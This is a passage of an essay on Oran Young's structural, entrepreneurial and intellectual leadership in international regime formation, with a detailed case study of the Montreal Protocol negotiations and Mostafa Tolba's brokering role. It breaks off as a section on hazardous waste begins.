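# Structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership in forming international regimes, and what it means for AI governance

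## Regimes, bargaining and the three kinds of leadership

An international regime is a set of rules, procedures and institutions that states accept for one area of their relations, such as trade, fishing or ozone protection. Regime formation runs from the day somebody puts a problem on the agenda to the day the parties adopt the rules. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1991) argued that the outcome depends heavily on leadership by particular people, and he distinguished three kinds. Structural leaders turn a state's material power into influence over the bargaining. Entrepreneurial leaders broker the deal. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas through which the parties understand the problem. Researchers have applied the distinction mostly to environmental treaties, but it can also help explain how far governments get in their more recent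 negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI).

### What counts as a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge", and most later work starts from this definition. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and duties, rules specify what a state must or must not do, and decision-making procedures set out how members make collective decisions. Members can change the rules and still have the same regime, but if they abandon its principles and norms, they replace the regime or end it.

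A regime is also more than a short-term arrangement or a signed text. Krasner takes the example of the Korean War from the political scientist Robert Jervis. The belligerents observed certain restraints, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but only while this served their short-term interests, so Jervis would not call it a regime. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) uses the term "dead letter regimes" for cases where written rules exist but the parties' expectations do not converge on them, such as the many truces in Bosnia. It reserves "classic regime" for cases like world trade and ozone, where states regularly appeal to the rules and mostly follow them.

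Cooperation under a regime can survive a decline in relations between its members. When relations between East and West worsened between 1979 and 1984, the states around the Baltic kept their environmental regime running and cancelled no meetings of its consultative committees, as Levy and colleagues report. Cooperation on the working conditions of foreign journalists, for which no regime existed, deteriorated over the same period. These cases count against scholars who doubted that regimes mattered, such as Susan Strange, whom Krasner quotes as saying that regimes were "only too easily upset" by shifts in bargaining power or national interest.

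### Why states that would all gain can still fail

States may fail to form a regime even when every one of them would be better off with some regime than with none. Young explained why in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), two years before his article on leadership. He described a process he called institutional bargaining, in which parties negotiate the rules themselves, usually by consensus and while uncertain about who will gain. In standard models of bargaining, two parties know every possible deal and haggle over which one to pick, whereas institutional bargaining involves many parties who have to discover the possible deals as they negotiate.

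The consensus rule gives every state bargaining power because the agreement needs its consent. A state that likes the proposed treaty may still hold back to see what else it can get. States can also form a blocking coalition, a group whose joint refusal makes the agreement worthless, as when the few main producers of a pollutant all stay outside a treaty that a hundred other countries have signed. Young notes that parties remain free under consensus to use threats, promises and side payments (money, technology or other benefits that a party receives for joining).

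Keohane (1982) points out in *The Demand for International Regimes* that any bargain reflects what each party would lose without one. The state that needs an agreement less therefore gets better terms. This gives every delegation a reason to make threats, walk out, play down the problem or stall, so that it looks as if it could accept failure. When several delegations do this at once, the talks can collapse even though all of them would have preferred a deal. Each negotiator also has to bargain at home with ministries, firms and legislators, who may reject the result.

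Uncertainty can hinder or help agreement. A government that cannot tell how much a rule will burden it in twenty years may refuse to sign. But states that do not know which side of a rule they will later be on have less reason to fight for a lopsided one. Young calls this the "veil of uncertainty", a term he borrows from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. On balance, the obstacles to agreement make the process slow. Levy and colleagues find that it is not uncommon for two decades or more to pass between an issue's first appearance and an agreement.

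### What each kind of leader does

Young defines leadership as the actions of individuals who try to "solve or circumvent the collective action problems" that keep the parties to institutional bargaining from reaching joint gains. (In a collective action problem, each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off.) This definition is narrower than ordinary usage in two ways. It concerns individuals, whereas most theory of the time concerned states; Young wanted to "bring the individual back in". It also ties leadership to gains that the parties share, so merely winning for one side does not count as leadership.

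A structural leader acts for a state and finds ways to use its material power to move negotiations toward agreement. Material power means resources that others need or fear losing, such as markets, money, technology and military force. A state's own share in causing the problem is also a resource, since no climate treaty gets far without the largest emitters. The leader might offer access to a market, threaten to close it, or buy off one member of a blocking coalition. A large state that has this power but ignores the talks, or uses all its weight to stop them, is not exercising structural leadership. It is fair to ask whether threats count as leadership at all, as the political theorist Robyn Eckersley later did in work on climate negotiations.

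Entrepreneurial leaders rely on negotiating skill. They frame the issues so that the parties notice what they could gain together, devise new formulas for a deal, and build support until the parties agree. These brokers need not have the backing of a powerful state. Mostafa Tolba, who brokered the ozone agreement, was a UN official, and Tommy Koh, who presided over the last phase of the law of the sea conference, came from Singapore. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik has argued, however, that governments can usually do this work for themselves. Chairs are well placed to broker agreements, but they also have interests. Tallberg, who studied the chairs of international negotiations, argues that their position lets them raise the chance of an agreement and shift it towards the outcome they prefer.

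Intellectual leaders produce and spread ideas or knowledge that change how the parties see the problem and its solutions. Scientists, economists or members of a commission can do this without ever entering the negotiating room. Young writes that ideas act as an independent force, and that causation between ideas and interests runs in both directions. He partly accepts the objection that powerful interests pay for ideas and decide which ones circulate, since he agrees that interested parties try to control ideas.

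Structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership correspond to power, interests and knowledge, which scholars had already used to explain regimes. The three kinds tend to matter at different times. According to Levy and colleagues, intellectual leadership is most prominent while an issue is getting onto the agenda, and entrepreneurial leadership is most prominent when the parties are choosing the rules. Once the rules have to work in practice, imposition becomes much less useful, and powerful states often achieve more by helping weaker states comply than by threatening them.

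Young expected the three kinds of leadership to work in combination, and wrote that "much of the real work of regime formation" happens in their interplay. Somebody with a market to offer can bring a reluctant government to the table, but a text that a hundred delegations will accept still needs drafting, and the drafters need an account of the problem that the delegations believe. The evidence for the general claim is weaker than it looks. Levy and colleagues report that key individuals provided leadership at turning points in virtually every successful case, but anyone who writes the history of a successful negotiation will find somebody prominent in it. A set of failures in which such people were missing, or were present and made no difference, would be more informative.

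Students of domestic politics recognise a further kind, charismatic leadership, in which someone wins followers by force of personality and imposes a vision on them, often a messianic one. Young left it out because he saw no evidence that it plays a significant part in bargaining between states. He also responded to Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, which suggested that large numbers of self-interested actors can learn to cooperate without a leader. Young allowed that they might, but pointed out that Axelrod's players adjust to one another's moves over time and don't have to negotiate a text.

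### The rival view: one dominant state

When Young wrote, the best-known explanation of how regimes form was hegemonic stability theory. It holds that stable international rules need one dominant state, a hegemon, to supply and uphold them. The economist Charles Kindleberger drew the idea from the Great Depression. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) writes that panic spread through the currency markets in 1931 with no international lender of last resort to stop it. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the means to lend but had not recognized their responsibility to do so.

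Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, set out the general argument behind the story. A stable world economy is a public good, meaning that it benefits every country whether or not that country contributes. A small or middling country knows that its own contribution will hardly affect the result, so it leaves the effort to others, and in a world of only such countries nobody provides the good. A hegemon is large enough to provide it alone and gains enough to want to. Kindleberger therefore concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Robert Gilpin and Krasner put security first in a rival version of the theory. They argue that states worry about who gains more, and that only a dominant state can open its markets without endangering itself.

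In the 1970s all three men predicted that American decline would bring instability and closed markets. By Webb and Krasner's figures, American output fell from about 58 per cent of the rich countries' total in 1953 to about 40 per cent in 1970, yet trade kept growing faster than the world economy. This is only limited evidence against the theory, because the American share then stayed near 40 per cent until 1986, so the full collapse of a hegemon was never tested. The theory also has more serious problems. Keohane observed that it covers only the supply of regimes, not why states demand them, and that it cannot explain why some institutions outlast others in the same field. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent strand, in which the hegemon provides for all, from a coercive one, in which it makes the others contribute. Both strands assume that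 the lesser states cannot organise themselves. When Snidal dropped that assumption, simple models showed that a hegemon's decline can leave the states better off as a group, with a better distribution of the gains. In 1995 Levy and colleagues reported that recent case studies gave the theory little support.

In Young's account, a dominant state may help form a regime, but someone has to turn its dominance into offers and pressure that move the other states. By Kindleberger's own account, nobody in Washington did this in 1931. Several states of middling power may also form a regime without a hegemon if a broker finds terms they can all accept.

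### A worked example

Two hypothetical states, X and Y, could agree on either of two sets of rules. Option 1 writes X's existing standards into the treaty and leaves Y to pay for the adjustment. It is worth 6 to X and −1 to Y. Option 2 does the reverse, so it is worth −1 to X and 6 to Y. If they fail to agree, things stay as they are, which is worth 0 to each.

| Outcome | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
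| Option 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Option 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Option 1, with X paying Y 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Even mix of the two options | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No agreement, after the new evidence | −3 | −3 |

Either option would create a joint gain of 5. Under consensus they get neither, since Y vetoes option 1 and X vetoes option 2.

If X has money to spare, its negotiator can offer Y a side payment of 2. Option 1 then yields 4 for X and 1 for Y, and both prefer it to failure. This is a generous form of structural leadership. Any payment above 1 and below 6 would also work, so Y may stall in the hope of getting 5. X could instead threaten to close its market if the talks fail, which would leave Y with −2. Y would then accept option 1 at −1. The rules would be established and the joint gain would still be 5, but Y would be worse off than before anyone raised the subject. Y would hardly count as a follower in the sense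 that matters for leadership, which is someone who accepts a leader's proposal or purpose and is free to refuse it.

Even a broker without money or a market could see that each state cares about the rules for its own industry, and propose option 1 for half of the field and option 2 for the other half. If the payoffs divide evenly, each state gets 2.5. The states could have thought of this themselves, but each had a reason to keep quiet about what it would settle for.

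Suppose scientists now show that leaving the problem alone will give each state −3, and that either set of rules would prevent the damage. Both options now beat failure for both parties, and this change came from new knowledge alone, without any offer or draft compromise. Yet the evidence doesn't settle which option to choose, and each state still wants its own. Y can concede and take −1, or hold out for 6 and risk −3. Holding out has the higher expected payoff as long as Y puts the chance of a breakdown below 7 in 9, and the same is true for X. (The economist Frederik Zeuthen called this readiness to gamble "risk willingness", and Young draws on him in discussing bargaining power.) If failure gave each state −30, the threshold would drop to 7 in 36, or less than one in five. Worse expected damage makes holding out riskier but still doesn't determine which option the states should choose,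 so a broker who proposes an even split may still be needed.

Real negotiations are often harder than this example. After the new evidence, X and Y have what game theorists call a coordination problem, in which neither gains by abandoning an option once they have settled on it. In many real cases, however, a state does best by quietly cheating while the others keep the rules. As Levy and colleagues note, the parties must then also worry about how to secure compliance.

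### Leadership by example

The leaders described so far all try to move the other parties through offers, formulas or arguments. A government can also act first at home and show that a policy works. Later authors added this to Young's list as leadership by example, also called exemplary or directional leadership. But a government that acts first may not mean to lead. In 2017, Duncan Liefferink and Rüdiger Wurzel proposed a distinction between leaders, who seek to attract followers, and pioneers, who adopt strict policies mainly for domestic reasons. *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance* (Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) explains this distinction and includes Denmark's action against nitrate pollution in the 1990s as a case of a pioneer.

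The scheme sorts states by their ambition at home and abroad. A state with little of either is a laggard. A pioneer has high ambitions only at home, while a symbolic leader has them only abroad and asks other states to do what it does not do itself. A state with high ambitions in both is a pusher. Some pushers act regardless of what other states do, while others make their own policy conditional on it. The scheme is looser than Young's idea of leadership, since a pioneer need not pursue any collective goal. It also classifies states by their intentions and domestic policy, without considering whether other states followed them.

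It is hard to prove that one government followed another. Two governments may pass similar laws because they faced similar problems, and the one that moved earlier may then take credit for a policy the other would have adopted anyway. Liefferink and colleagues count a government as a follower on climate policy only if it adopted a measure with reference to someone else's earlier adoption.

### Telling leadership from bargaining

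The whole literature has the same difficulty. *Leadership Revisited* (Skodvin and Andresen, 2006) found the current concepts of leadership so ambiguous that leadership can hardly be separated from other bargaining behaviour, and it found the same ambiguity in the case studies. In the worked example, X's side payment of 2 could be leadership or a rich state buying the treaty it wanted, and the numbers would be the same in both cases. Appeals to motive help little, because negotiators nearly always claim to serve the common good while also serving their governments.

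The objection to the labels is sound, and a definition alone will not answer it. It would be better to ask the same three questions about every negotiation and base the labels on the answers. The first is who had material power, and whether anyone used it to move the parties towards an agreement. An offer or threat followed by a changed position is evidence of that, but the size of an economy is not. The second is who acted as broker. Evidence of brokering is a formula that can be traced to a person and that the parties had failed to produce themselves. The third is whose ideas changed what governments wanted, rather than being quoted to support what they wanted already.

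The next question is what would probably have happened without these people, and the other questions depend on it. If X and Y were a week from agreeing to the even split anyway, the broker who proposed it brought the agreement forward by only a week. The answer is always an estimate. It is most reliable when the record shows a deadlock, a dated intervention and a delegation that changed its position soon afterwards, and least reliable when several people were pushing in the same direction at once, as is common in successful negotiations.

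## The Montreal Protocol: American pressure, ozone science and Mostafa Tolba

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut, and later to end, the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This layer lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The most important of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam because they were stable and safe to handle. Every country has since joined the treaty. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosted the talks, reported on the sessions as they happened, and the American government has declassified many of its papers. Historians can therefore check much of what the participants later said about their own importance.

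### What the scientists changed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone there. Industry disputed this. Consumers in North America and Europe boycotted spray cans, and national laws followed, as Molina and the lawyer Durwood Zaelke recall in an essay for *Protecting our atmosphere for generations to come*, UNEP's 2012 collection for the treaty's 25th anniversary. Of everyone involved in the protocol, Molina and Rowland have the clearest claim to intellectual leadership, because before 1974 no government had a reason to want fewer CFCs.

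Governments took another eleven years to agree on a convention, which they adopted in Vienna on 22 March 1985. It provided mainly for research and cooperation and contained no controls. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist and former cabinet minister who headed UNEP from 1975 to 1992, opened the conference. In *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba (1985) admitted that nobody had yet recorded a statistically significant loss of total ozone, and that the theories sometimes changed between meetings, but he wanted governments to act anyway. Output of the two main CFCs in 1983 was 21 per cent below its 1974 peak, but only because firms had put less of them into aerosols. Other uses were growing, and total output had started to rise again.

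Two months later a paper in *Nature* reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was so much larger than expected that scientists had at first suspected their instruments, as Molina and Zaelke recall. The hole made the threat look much closer, yet governments signed the treaty before scientists had confirmed what caused it. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university timeline, a conference confirmed the role of chlorine chemicals in November 1987, two months after the signing. In April 1987, West Germany's delegate had told the others that strict proof of harm to health would probably arrive only when it was too late to act. So the science lowered the amount of proof that governments asked for, but it did not compel anybody to sign.

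UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA, the European Commission and others had produced a joint assessment in 1986, but Americans and Europeans still left the February 1987 round of talks with quite different forecasts. UNEP then brought the main modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, and had each of them run the same nine scenarios. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), prepared for the April round, the models mostly differed from one another by less than each model's own margin of error. They projected that a true worldwide freeze on emissions would hold ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050, but that controls on the two main CFCs alone would not be enough. Tolba told the delegates that they could no longer use scientific dissent as a reason to oppose controls. Some still tried to, with Japan complaining that nobody had invited it to Würzburg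 and European producers questioning the growth rates in the scenarios.

Scientists also gave the negotiators a common measure for different gases. A gas's ozone-depleting potential is the amount of ozone a given weight of it destroys relative to CFC-11, which is set at 1. On the April figures, CFC-113, a solvent, scored 0.8, and halon 1301, which puts out fires in aircraft, scored 10. A government could now add up different gases and choose which to cut first, with a cut of 25 tonnes of CFC-113 counting the same as a cut of 20 tonnes of CFC-11. A government could not cheat by switching from one harmful gas to another, because the substitute would count too.

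### American power and the fight over how to use it

When the talks on controls opened in Geneva in December 1986, the United States wanted a freeze followed by a long-term cut of about 95 per cent. The European Community (EC) had previously been willing only to limit output to 30 per cent above existing levels. The *International Herald Tribune* reported that it was now offering to freeze two of the five important CFCs. Canada, Switzerland and the Nordic countries sided with the United States, while Japan and the Soviet Union were closer to the EC.

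Richard Benedick, a career diplomat, led the American delegation. The United States had a huge market, and its industry was ahead in the search for substitutes. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated several of the main articles, said in an oral history published by ADST, an American association for diplomatic studies, that DuPont was already working on replacement gases while the British firm ICI had none yet. Fast cuts would therefore favour American producers. According to Reinstein, Benedick believed the EC was protecting ICI and fell out with Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Commission's director general for the environment. Reinstein thought the quarrel soured relations for years, including in the climate talks.

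The United States also wanted the treaty to hurt countries that stayed out. Its delegate told the April round that the protocol should "make it unprofitable" for them to refuse their share of responsibility. Reinstein illustrates the worry with refrigerators. The new gases cost more and worked slightly less well, so a Korean manufacturer who kept using CFCs could undercut American ones in their own market.

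The treaty deals with this in stages, as the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows:

- Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals themselves from non-parties.
- Within three years they had to list products that contain the chemicals, and then ban those too unless they had objected to the list.
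- Within five years they had to decide whether they could restrict goods that manufacturers make with the chemicals but that do not contain them, such as electronics.
- A country that stayed out but could prove that it kept to the same limits could escape the bans.

A legal expert from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) advised that trade law allowed such measures to protect life and health. He added that a longer list of banned goods would make a challenge more likely.

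These clauses protected both the United States and the EC against everyone else, and were not just a way for Washington to put pressure on Brussels. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) for the February round records that the EC itself supported a total ban on CFC imports from non-parties. The clauses may well have worked, since Reinstein says that everybody joined in the end and that governments never had to impose the restrictions. But some countries joined for other reasons, including money, and it is hard to measure the effect of a threat that was never carried out.

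The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) uses declassified papers to describe how the American position nearly collapsed in the spring of 1987. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a second cut of 30 per cent. They thought a 20 per cent treaty might be worse than none, because it would give a false sense of having done enough. They also warned that if the talks failed, American courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American firms alone. By Keohane's reasoning, this risk should have weakened Benedick abroad, since his own country stood to lose from a breakdown, but at home it gave opponents of regulation a reason to want a treaty.

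In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, produced a cost-benefit study. The council estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly a hundred times the costs. The further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared to be worth the cost. On 18 June Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not "have the answers". Within a week he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

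Nobody knows exactly what persuaded Reagan. Benedick credited the behind-the-scenes intervention of George Shultz, the secretary of state. The National Security Archive also cites the economists' study and the weakness of Reagan's conservative allies during the Iran-Contra scandal. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, later told TIME that the president was especially supportive once it was clear that business was in favour and that there was a market for alternatives. The American market was the same size in May as in July, but a few officials determined whether the country would use it to push for a cut of 50 per cent or settle for 20. This part of the story best fits Young's account of structural leadership.

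### Tolba's method

Tolba took no personal part in the first two rounds, which the Austrian Winfried Lang chaired. In February 1987 John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, met Tolba and urged him to step in. He did so when the third round opened in Geneva on 27 April.

Tolba first proposed that governments freeze production and use at 1986 levels in 1990, then cut them by 20 per cent of those levels every two years until production reached zero in 2000. Scientists would check every four years whether the next reductions were still necessary. Norway and Sweden liked the plan. In the same plenary debate, the EC offered an automatic cut of 20 per cent, which it called the strictest level that most countries could accept. Between a full phase-out and a 20 per cent cut, a 50 per cent cut began to look like a compromise. Tolba may have intended this, though no document from the time records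 it.

Next he moved the hardest article out of the plenary, where more than thirty delegations sat with observers from industry and environmental groups. He gave it to a small group made up only of heads of delegation, from the United States, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, Denmark, Belgium and the European Commission. In a group like that, people can suggest a number without having to defend it in public. But no developing country took part. Ghana's delegate complained that week that too few experts from developing countries were involved in preparing the protocol, and Venezuela's said that the round had not treated developing countries' situation in enough depth.

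Tolba then issued a draft in his own name, which let the delegations take it home without having agreed to it. None of them formally agreed. Canada, Switzerland, New Zealand and the Nordic countries thought it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. After a similar group met in Brussels at the end of June, he put his own figures into the next version, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987). The table shows how the text changed from Lang's draft in February to the treaty in September. The years in the first three rows are counted from the treaty's entry into force, and the percentages are shares of 1986 levels.

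| Text | Freeze | First cut | Further cut | Vote on the further cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang, February | 1–3 years | 10–50% (illustrative) | left blank | happens unless two-thirds object, or only if two-thirds confirm |
| Tolba, April | 2 years | 20% at 4 years | 30% at 6 or 8 years | at 6 years if a majority agree, or at 8 years unless two-thirds object |
| Tolba, July | 1 year | 20% at 4 years | 30% at 8 or 10 years | happens unless two-thirds object, with half of consumption |
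| Treaty, September | mid-1989 | 20% from July 1993 | 30% from July 1998 | happens unless two-thirds object, with two-thirds of consumption |

### Why the default mattered

Tolba's April draft left open whether the last cut would need a majority vote or would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties objected. If the treaty had 30 parties and all of them voted, the first rule would require 16 votes for the cut, so 15 governments could block it. Under the second rule, blocking it would take 20 votes, so 11 supporters could save it.

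The rules also give governments that oppose a cut different incentives. Under the first rule, they can ask for another study or drag out the meeting, because no cut happens unless the parties agree to one. Under the second, delay works against them, because the cut takes effect unless they build a large coalition before the deadline and vote in public to let more ozone-destroying gas into the air.

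Firms would read the rules the same way. A company that expects the parties to argue for years has little reason to spend money on a substitute, but it has to prepare for a cut that is already in the treaty. This is why Thomas wanted what a State Department memo called a "quasi-automatic" schedule. To get an automatic cut, its supporters had to accept a later date. In April, the automatic version came two years later than the one that needed a majority.

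The final text makes cancellation harder still. It requires the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties must represent at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption. One party or bloc with just over a third of consumption could preserve the cut even if all the others voted to cancel it. The United States proposed this weighting, which built its current material power into the voting rules for the next decade. In July, Whitehead reported to the White House in a letter for the State Department (1987) that several participants had questioned the American proposal to give more weight to large producers and consumers.

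Cuts beyond 50 per cent would take effect only if the parties voted for them. But a vote by two-thirds of the parties, accounting for half of consumption, would bind every party after six months, without national ratification. This provision allowed the parties to tighten the treaty quickly after 1987.

### The parts that other people brokered

The talks nearly stopped over what to control, a dispute Tolba does not seem to have solved. The EC wanted to control production only, while the Americans and most others wanted to control consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein explains that about 40 per cent of European output was exported, so under a limit on production European firms could keep supplying their customers at home and cut exports instead.

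Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, uses 60 and exports 40. If the treaty cuts only production by 20 per cent, the country makes 80 tonnes. It can still use 60 and export 20, so its own users lose nothing and its foreign customers lose half their supply. If the treaty cuts only consumption by 20 per cent, home use is limited to 48 tonnes, but the factories can keep making 100 as long as foreign buyers take the other 52. If the treaty cuts both, the country makes 80 tonnes and can use no more than 48, which leaves 32 to export. Home users and foreign customers then each lose a fifth of their supply.

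Reinstein says that he and a friend at the European Commission worked out this compromise over dinner and too much beer in Geneva. Both had orders to hold firm, so they asked Ingrid Kokeras, a Swedish delegate, to propose it, and pretended to find it interesting. The Europeans agreed fairly easily, but the EPA did not, and Reinstein had to push it through in Washington during the final week of the Montreal talks.

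This is also a participant's flattering account of his own role, but the official record supports part of it. UNEP reported that the new formula in April drew on proposals by Sweden and the EC and was widely accepted. The stalemate was perhaps less total than Reinstein remembers, since the EC had already said in the plenary that it was looking for a compromise and could accept controls on imports as well as production. Still, he and his colleague were acting as brokers, although each worked for one of the two main adversaries. The episode fits well with Moravcsik's point that governments can often do the brokering themselves.

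Several parties also shaped the treatment of developing countries. In April, Canada proposed an article that would exempt countries for five or ten years if they consumed less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per head. The treaty let developing countries delay each control by ten years as long as their consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per head. Tolba wrote in 2012 that "we" persuaded the developed countries to accept this, and that it took three-quarters of the world's countries out of the negotiation. He placed this agreement before his work on the objections of the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union. But the July draft still had the lower thresholds and the choice between five and ten years, so the final bargain must have come later than he remembered.

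### Montreal, September 1987

By July negotiators had drafted most of the treaty, but the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union had not accepted the further 30 per cent cut. In Brussels the Commission's spokesman had resisted compromise, although Belgium and Denmark quietly supported the American position within the EC delegation. In September the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union all accepted the cut.

Tolba said in 2012 that he had talked privately with the heads of chemical companies. By his account, the Americans told him they were one or two years away from having substitutes, he passed this on to the Europeans with the Americans in the room, and both sides agreed to halve production and use by 2000. This is a plausible account of how a broker can help. European firms had good reason to distrust American claims about technology, and they might have believed them more readily when the Americans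 had to vouch for them in person. But the news that American firms nearly had substitutes could just as well have made the Europeans more afraid of losing the market.

Governments still had not agreed on how to make the cut when their ministers met in Montreal on 14 September. Tolba recalled that he asked for an adjournment as soon as the conference opened and continued negotiating informally. By the second day the press was suggesting that the talks would fail, and ministers left early to dress for the mayor's reception, expecting no treaty. The negotiators settled the last points late that afternoon. Tolba brought the news to the reception, and the conference adopted the text the next day.

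Tolba recalled these scenes in old age, 25 years after the events, and he is the hero of them. In the same essay he dates the Vienna Convention to 1984, although he opened the conference in March 1985. He also says that early in 1987 the EC would not agree to any reduction, but its delegate told the February round that some reduction could be a desirable precaution. His essay cannot establish how much the talks with industry or the adjournment mattered, especially where he is the only witness, although these discrepancies do not mean that he invented them.

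### Would there have been a treaty without him?

The best evidence in Tolba's favour is a confidential memo from May 1987, *Ozone Protection Negotiations*. In it, Assistant Secretary of State John Negroponte (1987) told his superiors that Tolba's "effective leadership" in Geneva had brought the countries within reach of an agreement. He was writing internally a week after the event and had no need to flatter outsiders. He did want Whitehead to send Tolba a message of thanks, however, which gave him some reason to be generous. The memo is also the source for Whitehead's request in February that Tolba step in. The State Department thus had a stake in Tolba's success, and it got much of what it wanted from him. Whitehead wrote in July that the main elements of the UNEP text would be very close to the American position, or at least much closer than earlier drafts. As Tallberg's work on chairs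 would lead one to expect, Tolba helped to produce an agreement and also moved it towards the outcome he preferred, which happened to be near Washington's.

The official reports make Tolba look less original. Lang's February draft already contained both defaults, and the EC offered its automatic 20 per cent cut in the plenary before Tolba's small group produced its text. The Swedes, Reinstein and his friend in the Commission found the formula, and Canada drafted the grace period. Any competent chairman would probably have secured a treaty with a freeze and a first cut of 20 per cent in 1987 or soon afterwards.

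The second cut is harder to imagine without Tolba. The EC, Japan, the Soviet Union and half of Reagan's cabinet opposed it. While the Reagan administration decided its position, Tolba kept the cut in successive drafts of a text that was UNEP's rather than the Americans'. Somebody else might have done this, but Lang had to leave the Geneva session on its second day, and nobody else was bringing the heads of delegation together. If Reagan had sided with Hodel, though, only a handful of small and middling countries would have backed the cut, and it is difficult to see how Tolba could have saved it. American support seems to have been necessary to reach 50 per cent, with Tolba's work a large help.

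### The fund for China, India and the rest

After the conference, the State Department told its embassies in *Cable State 319737* to press every host government to join before the end of 1988. In March 1988 a panel of scientists announced that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had refused to stop making CFCs, but three weeks after that refusal the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. A further assessment by WMO, NASA and UNEP confirmed losses well outside Antarctica. European firms had meanwhile caught up and were bringing out substitutes at about the same time as American firms, so cuts no longer threatened European industry as they had in 1987.

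In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a chemist by training, had become an ally. She had called a conference on ozone in March 1989, and Tolba (1990) pointed out in London that ratifications had since risen from 34 to 60.

Those 60 parties made and used over 90 per cent of the chemicals, so the countries outside the protocol were hardly to blame for the damage so far. But those countries included China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people. If their people bought refrigerators that ran on CFCs, they could cancel out much of the reduction made by everyone else. Tolba told the meeting that people in developing countries had more urgent worries, such as poverty and clean water. In bargaining terms, China and India could form a blocking coalition by carrying on as they were,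 and the grace period only postponed the problem. At the first meeting of the parties, in Helsinki in 1989, China and India led the demand for a special fund.

The Multilateral Fund that the parties set up in London was a side payment in the strict sense. It covered incremental costs, the extra costs a country bears because it follows the treaty. UNEP had estimated the need at around $3 billion over ten years, or about $300 million a year. The parties set the initial sum at $160 million for three years (Tolba remembered $180 million), with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Even the full $240 million came to only $80 million a year, so it was a first instalment. Thatcher attached a similar condition to Britain's share, promising at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal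 Protocol* (1990). By 2012 the fund had approved more than $2.8 billion for over 6,800 projects.

Developing countries received power as well as money. They held half of the 14 seats on the committee that managed the fund. The parties also changed the rule for tightening the controls, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) sets out. The 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the rich countries. The new rule required a two-thirds majority that included a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so each group had a veto.

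Tolba also helped bring this about. By his own account, the rich countries first opposed a fund, and he overcame their refusal by proposing that UNEP work out a mechanism for financial assistance. He then joined the heads of delegation and the British chairman, Chris Patten, in closed talks before the meeting adopted the decision without objection. But only the donors could supply the money, and they set the limits of the offer. One major contributor agreed to the programme on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations.

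## Tolba and UNEP after 1987: hazardous waste, biodiversity, climate and mercury

Tolba ran UNEP for another five years after Montreal and brokered two more treaties, on hazardous waste in 1989 and on biodiversity in 1992. He used much the same methods each time: small closed meetings, drafts from UNEP and a fixed deadline. The interests of the powerful states and the available knowledge differed, so these cases help to separate the effects of his skill from those of his circumstances. Governments gave the climate talks to someone else, and in 2013, long after he had retired, they agreed on a mercury treaty under UNEP.

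Much of the detail comes from *UNEP The First 40 Years* (2012), a history written for UNEP by Stanley Johnson, a British politician and conservationist. Johnson draws heavily on Tolba's recollections. He also quotes Fiona McConnell, who led the British delegation in the biodiversity talks and was much less admiring of Tolba.

### Hazardous waste: consent or a ban

By the mid-1980s stricter rules had made it expensive to dispose of toxic waste in rich countries, and traders were looking for cheaper places. In August 1986 the barge Khian Sea left Philadelphia with more than 14,000 tons of incinerator ash. The Bahamas and half a dozen other places turned it away. In January 1988 the crew dumped 4,000 tons in Haiti as fertiliser, and the captain later admitted that the rest had gone into the Atlantic and Indian Oceans.

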